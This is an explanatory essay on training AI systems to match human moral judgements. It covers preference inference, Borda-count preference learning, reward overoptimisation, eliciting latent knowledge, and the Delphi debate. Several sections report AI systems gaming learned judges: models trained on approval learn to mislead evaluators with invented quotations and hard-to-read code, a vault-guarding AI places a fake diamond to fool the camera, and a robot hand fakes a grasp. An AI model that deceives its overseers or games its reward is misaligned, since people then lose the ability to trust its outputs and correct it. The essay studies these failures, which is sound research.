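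Lee and colleagues measured these rates on ambiguous scenarios, keeping only those on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed, so the rates aren't estimates for moral questions in general. The eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of the selected scenarios, but in only about 17% of a random sample from the original set. No people answered the questions, so the results don't show whether the models exaggerate a human bias. Since inaction always means answering "no", a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would also appear to have omission bias.

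Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgements changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that such effects undermine earlier conclusions about what models prefer. Researchers testing for bias therefore have to vary the wording and layout before they can attribute a pattern to the model's view of the case.

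### Is it a mistake or a value?

In the experiments with levers and footbridges, people consistently rated harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, and usually identified that difference when asked to explain their ratings. Calling this preference for inaction a bias assumes that people would be better off without it, but perhaps they value not doing harm themselves. A model must distinguish between these two possibilities if it has to act on people's values and not just predict their answers.

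Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The resulting behaviour π is

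$$\pi = p(R)$$

A machine can observe π, but has to infer both *p* and *R*. Suppose a man refuses to pull a lever that would kill one person and save five. At least four explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To save as many lives as possible | Sensibly, except that he shrinks from acting |
| To do whatever he in fact does | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
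| To lose as many lives as possible | He gets what he wants only when he shrinks from acting |

Each explanation can be extended to predict everything the man will ever do, so watching him for longer would not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the problem remains even if the machine knows how a person would behave in every situation. Without assumptions about the planner, anything the machine does would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some possible set of wants.

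Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data by preferring the simplest. The paper's main result is that this fails here. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. "He wants to do whatever he does" needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of his values is probably longer, because it also has to record how strong each of his biases is. And any account has an opposite of almost the same length, since reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged:

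$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The planner −*p* treats every reward function as its negative. If it is paired with a negated reward function, the two minus signs cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. A short program can therefore turn any explanation of someone's behaviour into one with the opposite reward function.

The result assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. It needs this assumption because the length of a program depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how complicated human biases are.

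The problem applies to case judgements too, because giving a verdict is a kind of behaviour. Asking people whether they made a mistake produces another verdict, which could also be mistaken. A model could still predict people's verdicts correctly in every case, and so have full rule match, without containing any information about which of those verdicts people should want it to act on.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A few modest assumptions may be enough to infer the rest from data. For example, a machine might assume that people usually choose roughly what serves their goals, or that an answer that changes with the wording of the question is a mistake. The first assumption would rule out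 the man who supposedly wants deaths but almost always fails to get them.

We can tell from the assumption about wording that someone who answers "no" to both questions about the deer has made a mistake, but not which answer was wrong. A stronger assumption could settle that, but people may not accept it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other. Modest assumptions may well rule out the absurd explanations, but some difficult choices between plausible ones remain. Someone then has to state a rule about what counts as a mistake, which is the kind of work learning from cases was meant to avoid.

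### When people want different things

Suppose a hospital ward has to decide whether music may play until ten or must stop at eight. Sixty per cent of patients slightly prefer ten. The other 40% badly need the sleep. On a scale from 0 to 10, the majority would give ten o'clock a 6 and eight o'clock a 5, while the minority would give them 1 and 9. The averages are

$$\text{ten: } 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 1 = 4.0 \qquad \text{eight: } 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6.6$$

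If researchers ask each patient only which option is better, 60% will choose ten. The Bradley–Terry model gives ten the higher score, and a system trained to maximise that score will always choose it. The answers don't show how much the minority minds, so asking more patients will only make the scores more precise.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an answer but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge is, what instructions they had, or a passing mood. They proved that ordinary preference learning combines all these influences by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options. If researchers ask about all pairs equally often and the model can give each option any score, the scores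 will rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

With two options, the Borda count follows the majority, but adding options can change the result. Suppose the researchers also ask about having no music. The majority would rank the options ten, eight, none. The minority would enjoy music in the early evening but would rather have none than have it play until ten, so they would rank the options eight, none, ten.

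| Option | Preferred to ten | Preferred to eight | Preferred to none | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music until ten | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Music until eight | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| No music | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Eight o'clock now has the highest score, although 60% of patients still prefer ten o'clock to eight. The fitted scores predict that 58% will choose eight over ten. This happens without circular preferences, since a majority prefers ten o'clock to each alternative.

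In this case the Borda count gives some weight to the minority's strong feelings, because the minority ranks another option between eight and ten. But the result depends on which options the researchers include. If they had replaced the option of no music with stopping at nine, both groups would have ranked nine in the middle, and ten would have won with a Borda count of 60%. In chatbot training, the developers choose which replies to compare.

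The rule also gives judges a reason to lie. If the majority pretended to prefer silence to music until eight, the count for eight would fall from 70% to 40% and ten would win. Paid judges who know little about one another's answers may lack both the motive and the information to do this. The risk is greater when users give the feedback and care about the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the strength of people's preferences does harm. A company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These students prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This saves most students a little time, but deprives some of information they need to afford college.

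Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning does rank options by their average value to people if the variation in people's views follows the same pattern for every option. Random slips might roughly meet this condition, but the grants and music examples don't, because one group has much more at stake. They also proved that when the variation differs between options, no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

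Graded judgements could supply the missing information about how strong people's preferences are. A model trained on ratings in the usual way, by minimising squared error, learns the average rating of each option. But people use rating scales differently, and someone who wants more influence can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because some people who feel most strongly may want something terrible.

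### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Instead of giving each option one score, a model can predict a range of scores. In one version of the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, each option has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. Another version gives each option a probability for every point on a fixed scale, so it can represent two opposing camps with nobody in between.

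They tested both on a public collection from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers combined the halves without telling the model which was which. They then gave it pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For a more cautious choice, they judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range (the first percentile) instead of its average. These are the results for the version with a fixed scale:

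| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on which ordinary reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52% | 73% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 4% | 50% |
| One score, both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13% | 66% |

Predicting the range made the model safer only when the range was used to avoid replies that were good by one standard and terrible by the other. The method also detected that the data were mixed. In the version that predicted an average and a spread, differences between the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

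This is encouraging, but the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and moral disagreement between people may be harder to detect. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as varying independently, so it cannot represent that the patients who dislike music at ten are the same ones who want it to stop at eight. A 60–40 split between two options could come from either a small difference in scores with a narrow spread or a large difference with a wide one, and the model needs comparisons with other options to tell which.

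Choosing by the low end of the range is itself a moral decision. On the ward, it would protect the patients who need sleep, since their rating of 1 for ten o'clock is the lowest that either option receives. But if one patient in fifty could not bear any music, the same rule would favour silence for everyone. In moral advice, it might favour whichever option nobody strongly objects to, which could often mean doing nothing.

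Researchers can also fit a separate model to each group or person, as others did with the kidney decisions. This keeps the information about who wants what, and it suits choices that affect only the person concerned, such as how bluntly a personal assistant should speak. But it requires a record of who gave each answer, and it leaves less data for each model. Researchers also have to guess which groups matter. Dividing the patients by age would not help if the difference were between light and heavy sleepers.

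For decisions that people share, accurate models of every group don't determine what to do. The ward could follow the majority, maximise the average rating or protect whoever would be worst off, and the same predictions would lead to different choices. With ordinary preference learning, developers choose between these rules without noticing, through the voting rule in the loss and the options they compare. A model that represents the disagreement lets them choose deliberately, but they still need an argument about fairness to decide which rule to use.

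## Does the agreement survive unfamiliar cases and optimisation?

Most of the tests so far gave a model one case at a time, and many of those cases resembled its training examples. A model used to guide an AI system will also have to score cases unlike any that people judged. And if developers train a system to raise the model's score, the training will push the system towards whatever scores highly, including things the model scores highly by mistake.

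A model's agreement with people can survive unfamiliar cases but not optimisation. Suppose the model greatly overrates one white lie in a thousand. Someone who asks it about a few lies a week may go years without seeing a mistake. But a system that drafts 5,000 white lies and tells the one the model scores highest will almost certainly tell one the model overrates.

### From a few values to others

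Researchers can study unfamiliar cases by training a model on one narrow kind of moral question and testing it on others. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "projectability" to mean how well a lesson carries over as the test cases move further from the training cases. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and made it helpful without any safety training. It then gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 dangerous requests, such as those for malware or propaganda.

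The researchers wrote four "constitutions" of ten principles each, based respectively on consequences, duties, virtues and the AI's subordination to human authority. A larger model rewrote replies to harmful requests to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained the small model on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The small model therefore learned from an AI's application of written principles rather than from people's judgements, but the experiment still shows how far a model can generalise from narrow training.

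Some versions learned from many kinds of harmful request, and others only from requests about harassment or only from requests about illegal acts. The researchers removed anything about chemical or biological harm from the harassment set, and checked that the set about illegal acts contained no misinformation. These are the percentages of harmful answers, with Claude as the judge:

| Constitution | Varied training, all requests | Harassment only, all requests | Harassment only, chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, misinformation requests |
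|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Duties | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Virtues | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Subordination | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
| No safety training | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

Training on 500 replies about harassment more than halved the share of harmful answers about chemical and biological topics, but varied training reduced it much further, to between 8% and 14%. The constitution based on virtues was safest after varied training, while the one based on consequences was safest after training on harassment alone. A developer who compares principles only on familiar requests may therefore choose ones that work less well on unfamiliar requests.

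A model that had simply learned to refuse anything alarming would also do well on this test. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements of ethical belief. Before safety training, the model agreed with 63% of the duty-based statements and 61% of the utilitarian ones. After training on harassment alone, the version trained on duty-based replies agreed with 96% of the duty-based statements and 35% of the utilitarian ones. The version trained on consequence-based replies agreed with 32% and 84%. Training on replies about harassment had shifted the models' answers about ethics in general toward the theory behind those replies.

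Some of this shift may be a change in vocabulary, since the duty-based model's answers repeat phrases from its constitution, such as "inviolable moral standing", and the rewritten replies probably contained similar phrases. The spread was also uneven, as varied training left the duty-based model's agreement with statements about duty at 63% but cut its agreement with utilitarian ones to 16%.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 49 of them, they found 4,000 pairs of replies in public preference datasets in which one reply clearly fits the value better. They trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, then tested each trained model on all 66 values using 11,188 scenarios in which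 two values conflict.

They measured how much of the gap to full adherence the training closed. If a model acted on a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training and 80% afterwards, the training closed half the gap. A prediction method did well if it correctly ranked pairs of values by how much training on one increased adherence to the other.

Comparing written descriptions of the values hardly worked, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. For each value, the researchers recorded how a model's activity differed between replies that support the value and replies that oppose it, and counted two values as similar if these differences pointed the same way. No measure of similarity could have scored much above 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on one value may affect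 the other more than training on the other affects it.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The failure of the descriptions matters more for training on human judgements, because someone who collects verdicts about honesty cannot tell from the meaning of the words which other values will shift. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Developers therefore have to test values they did not train, and the model's internal activity can help them decide which to test first.

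The internal measure also helped predict how firmly a model would hold to its training. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into its conversations and let it continue. Models returned to their values more often when the values in their set had similar internal patterns, with a correlation of 0.43.

### Choosing the highest score

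Suppose a learned judge scores possible replies to a message. Each reply has a true quality, and its score is that quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge ranks two random replies correctly 75% of the time, about as often as some of the reward models described earlier. The expected quality of a reply with score *s* is

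$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}} = \frac{s}{2}$$

If a system writes 1,000 replies and sends the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average. Half of it, 2.3, is quality and the other half is error, because picking the highest score favours replies that are overrated as well as replies that are good. The judge is still worth using, since a random reply has an average quality of 0 and a perfect judge would find a reply with an average quality of only 3.2.

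In this example a longer search always helps, because half of any increase in the score is real. That changes if the judge makes a few very large errors. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a trap, with a true quality of 0 but a score of 10:

| Replies searched | Quality of the winner, without traps | Quality of the winner, with traps | Score of the winner, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
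| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

In overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality rises and then falls. An ordinary test of agreement would almost certainly miss this, because the traps hardly affect how often the judge is right.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised a system against the smaller models, either by choosing the best of *n* replies or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with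 the six-billion-parameter model.

They measured how far the system had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions of replies. The true score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{reinforcement}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation destroys them. With the first formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it also held for searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

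They think the decline comes mainly from unfamiliar cases. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to keep rewarding extra length, and the system trained with it will then write answers far longer than any the judges saw. Optimisation therefore produces unfamiliar cases, especially ones the reward model overrates.

A newer study asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

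$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developers allow. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. They tested the part about *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Without noise in the labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true score, though for the smallest reward model a curve based on log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well.

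This growth is very slow. If the gain were proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The reason is much the same as in the example with 1,000 replies, since the largest of *n* normally distributed numbers also grows roughly as the square root of log *n*. Both studies used a model in place of people, so they measure how far a learned judge departs from that model, but not the model's own mistakes.

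*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar problem in methods that train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of replies did not fix it and may have made it worse.

The most common remedy is to keep the system close to where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting point worked like stopping the training early. It prevented some of the decline but did not give a better true score at any given distance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that lower the score of replies the reward model is uncertain about. These methods would help with the traps in the example only if the judge were unsure about them.

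Other methods try to repair the score itself. *IR³* (2026) divides a learned reward into a part to keep and a part that systems exploit, then penalises or caps the exploited part. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) pools several models and sets their weights with a small number of samples of the true reward. In mathematics, reference answers can supply those samples. For values, the nearest equivalent is a small set of unusually careful human verdicts, which may still contain mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need to both limit optimisation and change the score, because less optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable score, and a repaired score can still fail under heavy optimisation.

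### What is so, or what the judge would say

These remedies depend on people recognising a bad result when they see it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a case where people would not. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted video, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might leave a fake diamond in front of the camera.

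If the system can predict the video that follows from such a plan, it presumably has information about the fake. So the researchers would like to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. At least two reporters fit those cases perfectly:

| What happens | Reporter that says what is so | Reporter that says what a viewer would believe |
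|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief openly carries it off | "no" | "no" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | "no" | "yes" |

Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter a direct translator, because it translates the system's own information into human terms, and the second a human simulator. The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, so the human simulator has the same error as the honest direct translator. If people mislabel any cases, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies their mistakes.

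They look for any plausible case in which a training plan fails, and they don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Translating might be simpler than imitating a person's whole way of drawing conclusions, in which case training might favour it.

The same split can arise with values. Suppose an assistant sorts someone's post and throws away an upsetting letter. People who see only how cheerful the recipient is that evening will approve, while many who know about the letter will not. A model could match the first group's verdicts on every possible case and still approve of throwing away upsetting letters. Rule match is therefore worth much less if the people being matched don't know what happened. Taken literally, a plan to replicate human judgement is a plan to train the human simulator.

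In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this problem in practice. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained models on two tasks to raise a score that imitated human approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to check each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to check each program.

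Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more often correct. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. These are the shares of wrong answers that they accepted:

| Task and source of the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

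The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. People were still trying, since they used all the available time on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused this. They found in the code that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the opening, which in about 87% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not reward it for doing so, it could learn only to sound right. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limits were part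 of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full story, used a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it did not fall as the score rose. They did not repeat the training on judgements of similar answers, the study with human judges or the programming task, where the code had also cut about a third of the problems short.

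Wen's results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give a reward model the facts it needs. They are better evidence about the situation Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe, in which the judge cannot get the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Whether a system learns to be right or to seem right depends partly on which the judge can reward. A judge of a moral case often knows only what someone else chose to tell them.

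### New questions, and where they stop helping

Irving and Askell's remedy for unfamiliar cases was to keep asking people about what the system now does. This should work well for errors that people can recognise. In the example with one trap in 10,000 replies, 700 comparisons of random replies would include a trap only 13% of the time. But a search through 10,000 replies exploits the judge's errors and picks a trap 63% of the time, so showing people the winners of a few such searches would soon reveal the problem.

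This is also why the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured may not limit the remedy. They fixed their comparisons in advance, and list comparisons chosen along the way as a subject for later work. Gao and colleagues did estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true score at the end is higher by

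$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Two rounds add 0.69β*d*, four add 1.39β*d* and eight add 2.08β*d*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate, and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

Their formula also shows that new labels reduce the damage described by β, which comes mostly from unfamiliar cases, but not the loss included in α, which comes from ordinary random error. In the example without traps, half of the winner's score would still be error no matter how many rounds were run, if each new judge were as noisy as the last.

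The remedy also depends on timing. If an assistant starts to hold back messages, people who check only the replies it writes will see nothing unusual. Asking people about a random sample of everything it does would eventually reveal the problem, but perhaps only after many messages had arrived late.

Asking people new questions doesn't help when they make the same mistake as the model. If people also give a trap a score of 10, labelling it again only makes the learned judge more confident. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. People judging from the same camera angle would have rewarded it again. A second camera would have solved that problem. For many moral cases, the equivalent is to tell the judges more about who knew what and who was affected. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a system capable enough to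 fool people watching through one camera may learn to fool people watching through several, and they don't want safety to depend on always having enough cameras.

When cases become too hard for people to judge, developers can only train on the ones people can judge and hope that what the model learns carries over. The evidence from Burns and colleagues' experiments with weak teachers is not very encouraging, since the students were only slightly better than their teachers at predicting people's preferences.

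Researchers have also tried to make training favour the honest reporter without any new labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator relies only on what a viewer can see, so it should give the same answer whenever the video looks the same, even if different things have happened. But a dishonest reporter could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary as much as honest ones, with no connection to what happened in the vault.

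The other option is to extend what people can judge. Irving and Askell propose doing this through debates between AI systems. If one system recommended the plan with the fake diamond, the other could win by pointing out the fake. That would help only if the judge could tell which system was right.

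## Should an AI reproduce people's case judgements at all?

A model could match people's verdicts on every unfamiliar case, even under heavy optimisation, and still be a bad guide, because the verdicts may be wrong. Such a model would have defended slavery if it had been trained on majority opinion in many nineteenth-century societies. Measuring how closely a model agrees with people therefore can't establish whether their case judgements are the right thing to copy.

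### Why copy them?

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for training Delphi on cases instead of principles. One is that machines struggle to apply abstract rules to complicated situations. Early AI researchers tried to write down the rules of intelligence in logic, but their programs couldn't handle the variety of the real world. Programs that learned from examples did much better.

This argument was stronger a few years ago. In the 2022 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that AI at the time could not understand and follow abstract directives. By 2025 they said only that applying such rules was hard, and companies now train models to follow long written policies. But the argument still applies where rules conflict, as honesty and kindness do when a friend asks how she looks, because people's verdicts show which rule should take priority.

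Jiang and colleagues' other reason is that whoever writes the principles imposes their own values on everyone who uses the system, and they don't think scientists should do that alone. Learning from many people's verdicts leaves fewer choices to the designers, though Jiang and colleagues admit that it still leaves some. Delphi's developers chose the collections, one of which excluded mercy killing and capital punishment, and they counted any rejection of a universal human right as an error. They point out that this last choice overrules anyone who supports slavery. Few people would object to that, but it is still a moral choice made by the developers rather than the crowd.

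### Rawls's decision procedure

Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to the philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests. He proposed collecting verdicts on particular cases and looking for principles that would yield the same verdicts.

Rawls wanted to collect verdicts only from competent judges. Such a judge needs no more than normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, be willing to reconsider, watch for their own prejudices, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls defined competence without mentioning the judge's conclusions. If a competent judge were simply someone who applied the right principles, the judge's agreement with those principles would be no evidence for them.

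He also accepted only some of a competent judge's verdicts, and he called these considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts, and must have given everyone concerned a chance to explain their side. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge must feel certain, and competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases at different times. The verdict must not come from deliberately applying an ethical theory, because then it would not be a fair test of that theory.

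Rawls called a set of principles an "explication" if a person who consciously applied them would reach the same verdict as the competent judges in each case. The principles need not be what caused the judges' verdicts, so an explication does not have to copy human moral thinking. But matching most of the verdicts is not enough, because a single considered judgement that the principles got wrong would count against them.

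Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a large-scale version of this procedure, which Rawls had no practical means of carrying out. Delphi follows the procedure much more loosely, because nobody tested its crowdworkers for competence and they judged short descriptions without hearing from anyone involved. Rawls would also have rejected the controversial kidney cases, although such cases reveal the most about people's priorities.

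Rawls used hard cases at a later stage, to test principles. He thought a principle gains support if it fits the considered judgements, if competent people accept it after open discussion, and if it settles questions that had puzzled them. It gains further support if people see that it conflicts with some of their judgements and decide that the judgements were mistaken. For example, people often blame others for traits that those others could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points this out, many withdraw the blame and keep the principle it conflicts with.

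A trained network can fit people's judgements without anyone stating the principle behind them, but people cannot discuss an unstated principle or compare it with their own convictions. Delphi therefore automates collecting verdicts and searching for a pattern in them, but leaves out the stages at which people could reject the pattern.

### Four ways a direct answer can be wrong

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell give four reasons why people's direct answers can be wrong.

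The most familiar problem is bias. Quick answers come mainly from fast, intuitive thinking, which is prone to prejudices such as favouring one's own group. Irving and Askell want slower deliberation to count as well.

People may also lack the knowledge to judge a case. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions may need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

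Other questions take too much thought. Nobody can compare all the possible transit systems for a city, even with every relevant fact to hand.

Lastly, the right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In some communities the right thing may be to return at least half. An outsider, however intelligent, could learn this by asking earlier players how much someone *should* return, but not by asking how much most people *do* return.

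These four problems need different remedies, and collecting more quick answers from the same people fixes none of them. Facts can help someone who lacks knowledge but may not help someone who is prejudiced. An expert from elsewhere may know less about a local custom than any resident.

### Does average opinion become moral authority?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole task of predicting moral judgements from text. They had already criticised Delphi's data in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, but their larger complaint is that Delphi turns a description into a prescription. The data record that certain people disapproved of an action, and Delphi answers "it's wrong". They argue that any system that gives moral verdicts tells people how to act, whatever its designers intend, and that it substitutes the average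 view for the correct one.

Talat and colleagues accept that averages work well for some questions, but they think it is a mistake to treat morality as one of them. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close, but anyone with a scale can check an ox's weight. They consider discrimination against Roma people wrong even though it has majority support in parts of Europe.

Jiang and colleagues defend their method with nearly the same comparison. If many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is usually better than a single guess, so averaging moral judgements might approach the moral truth, if there is one. If there isn't, the average still describes the morality that people share. Jiang and colleagues don't take a side on whether moral truth exists. But even if it does, averaging would not remove a shared bias such as prejudice against a minority.

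Talat and colleagues add that moral views improve because people argue with the majority, as opponents of slavery did. A model's verdicts have no author to argue with. The crowdworkers are responsible for their own answers but don't control the new ones a model produces from them. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part.

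Jiang and colleagues reply that reporting an opinion is different from endorsing it. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and its researchers would deny that they are promoting those views. Going from "most people think this" to "everyone should accept it" requires a further argument, and Jiang and colleagues say they have not made one. They also say that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

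The reply is fair to Delphi's data but less convincing about its answers. A survey report includes the question, the country and how opinion divided, while Delphi's answer may be only "it's rude". A model that predicts the spread of opinion could instead output a description, such as "Seven in ten American crowdworkers would call this rude". Even a description may influence people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to condemn an action if they think most others avoid it.

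The reply also fails once a system acts on the verdicts. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a program wrote stories by generating five possible next sentences and using Delphi's scores to choose between them. People rated the stories 12% to 31% higher on qualities such as care and fairness than the best alternatives. This use is harmless, but Delphi's description of opinion determined what the program wrote. Irving and Askell's plan would give a trained judge model the same role in much more important decisions.

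Talat and colleagues would rather build safety in directly. They want AI systems to assist human decisions the way a seat belt protects people, without any understanding of ethics. This suits machines with a narrow purpose. It is harder to see how it would work for an assistant that drafts a manager's reply to a worried employee, because some drafts will be more honest than others. Even if the manager makes the final decision, the assistant needs some standard for what to suggest.

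They also object that conflicting judgements cannot add up to a coherent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, because philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and only their final principles have to be consistent. This seems right, but Delphi doesn't work from its conflicting judgements towards consistent principles, as its developers acknowledge. It approved of practising drums at 12:00 and 12:15 in the afternoon but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat cruel when done in secret but okay "if others don't see it".

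### What people would think on reflection

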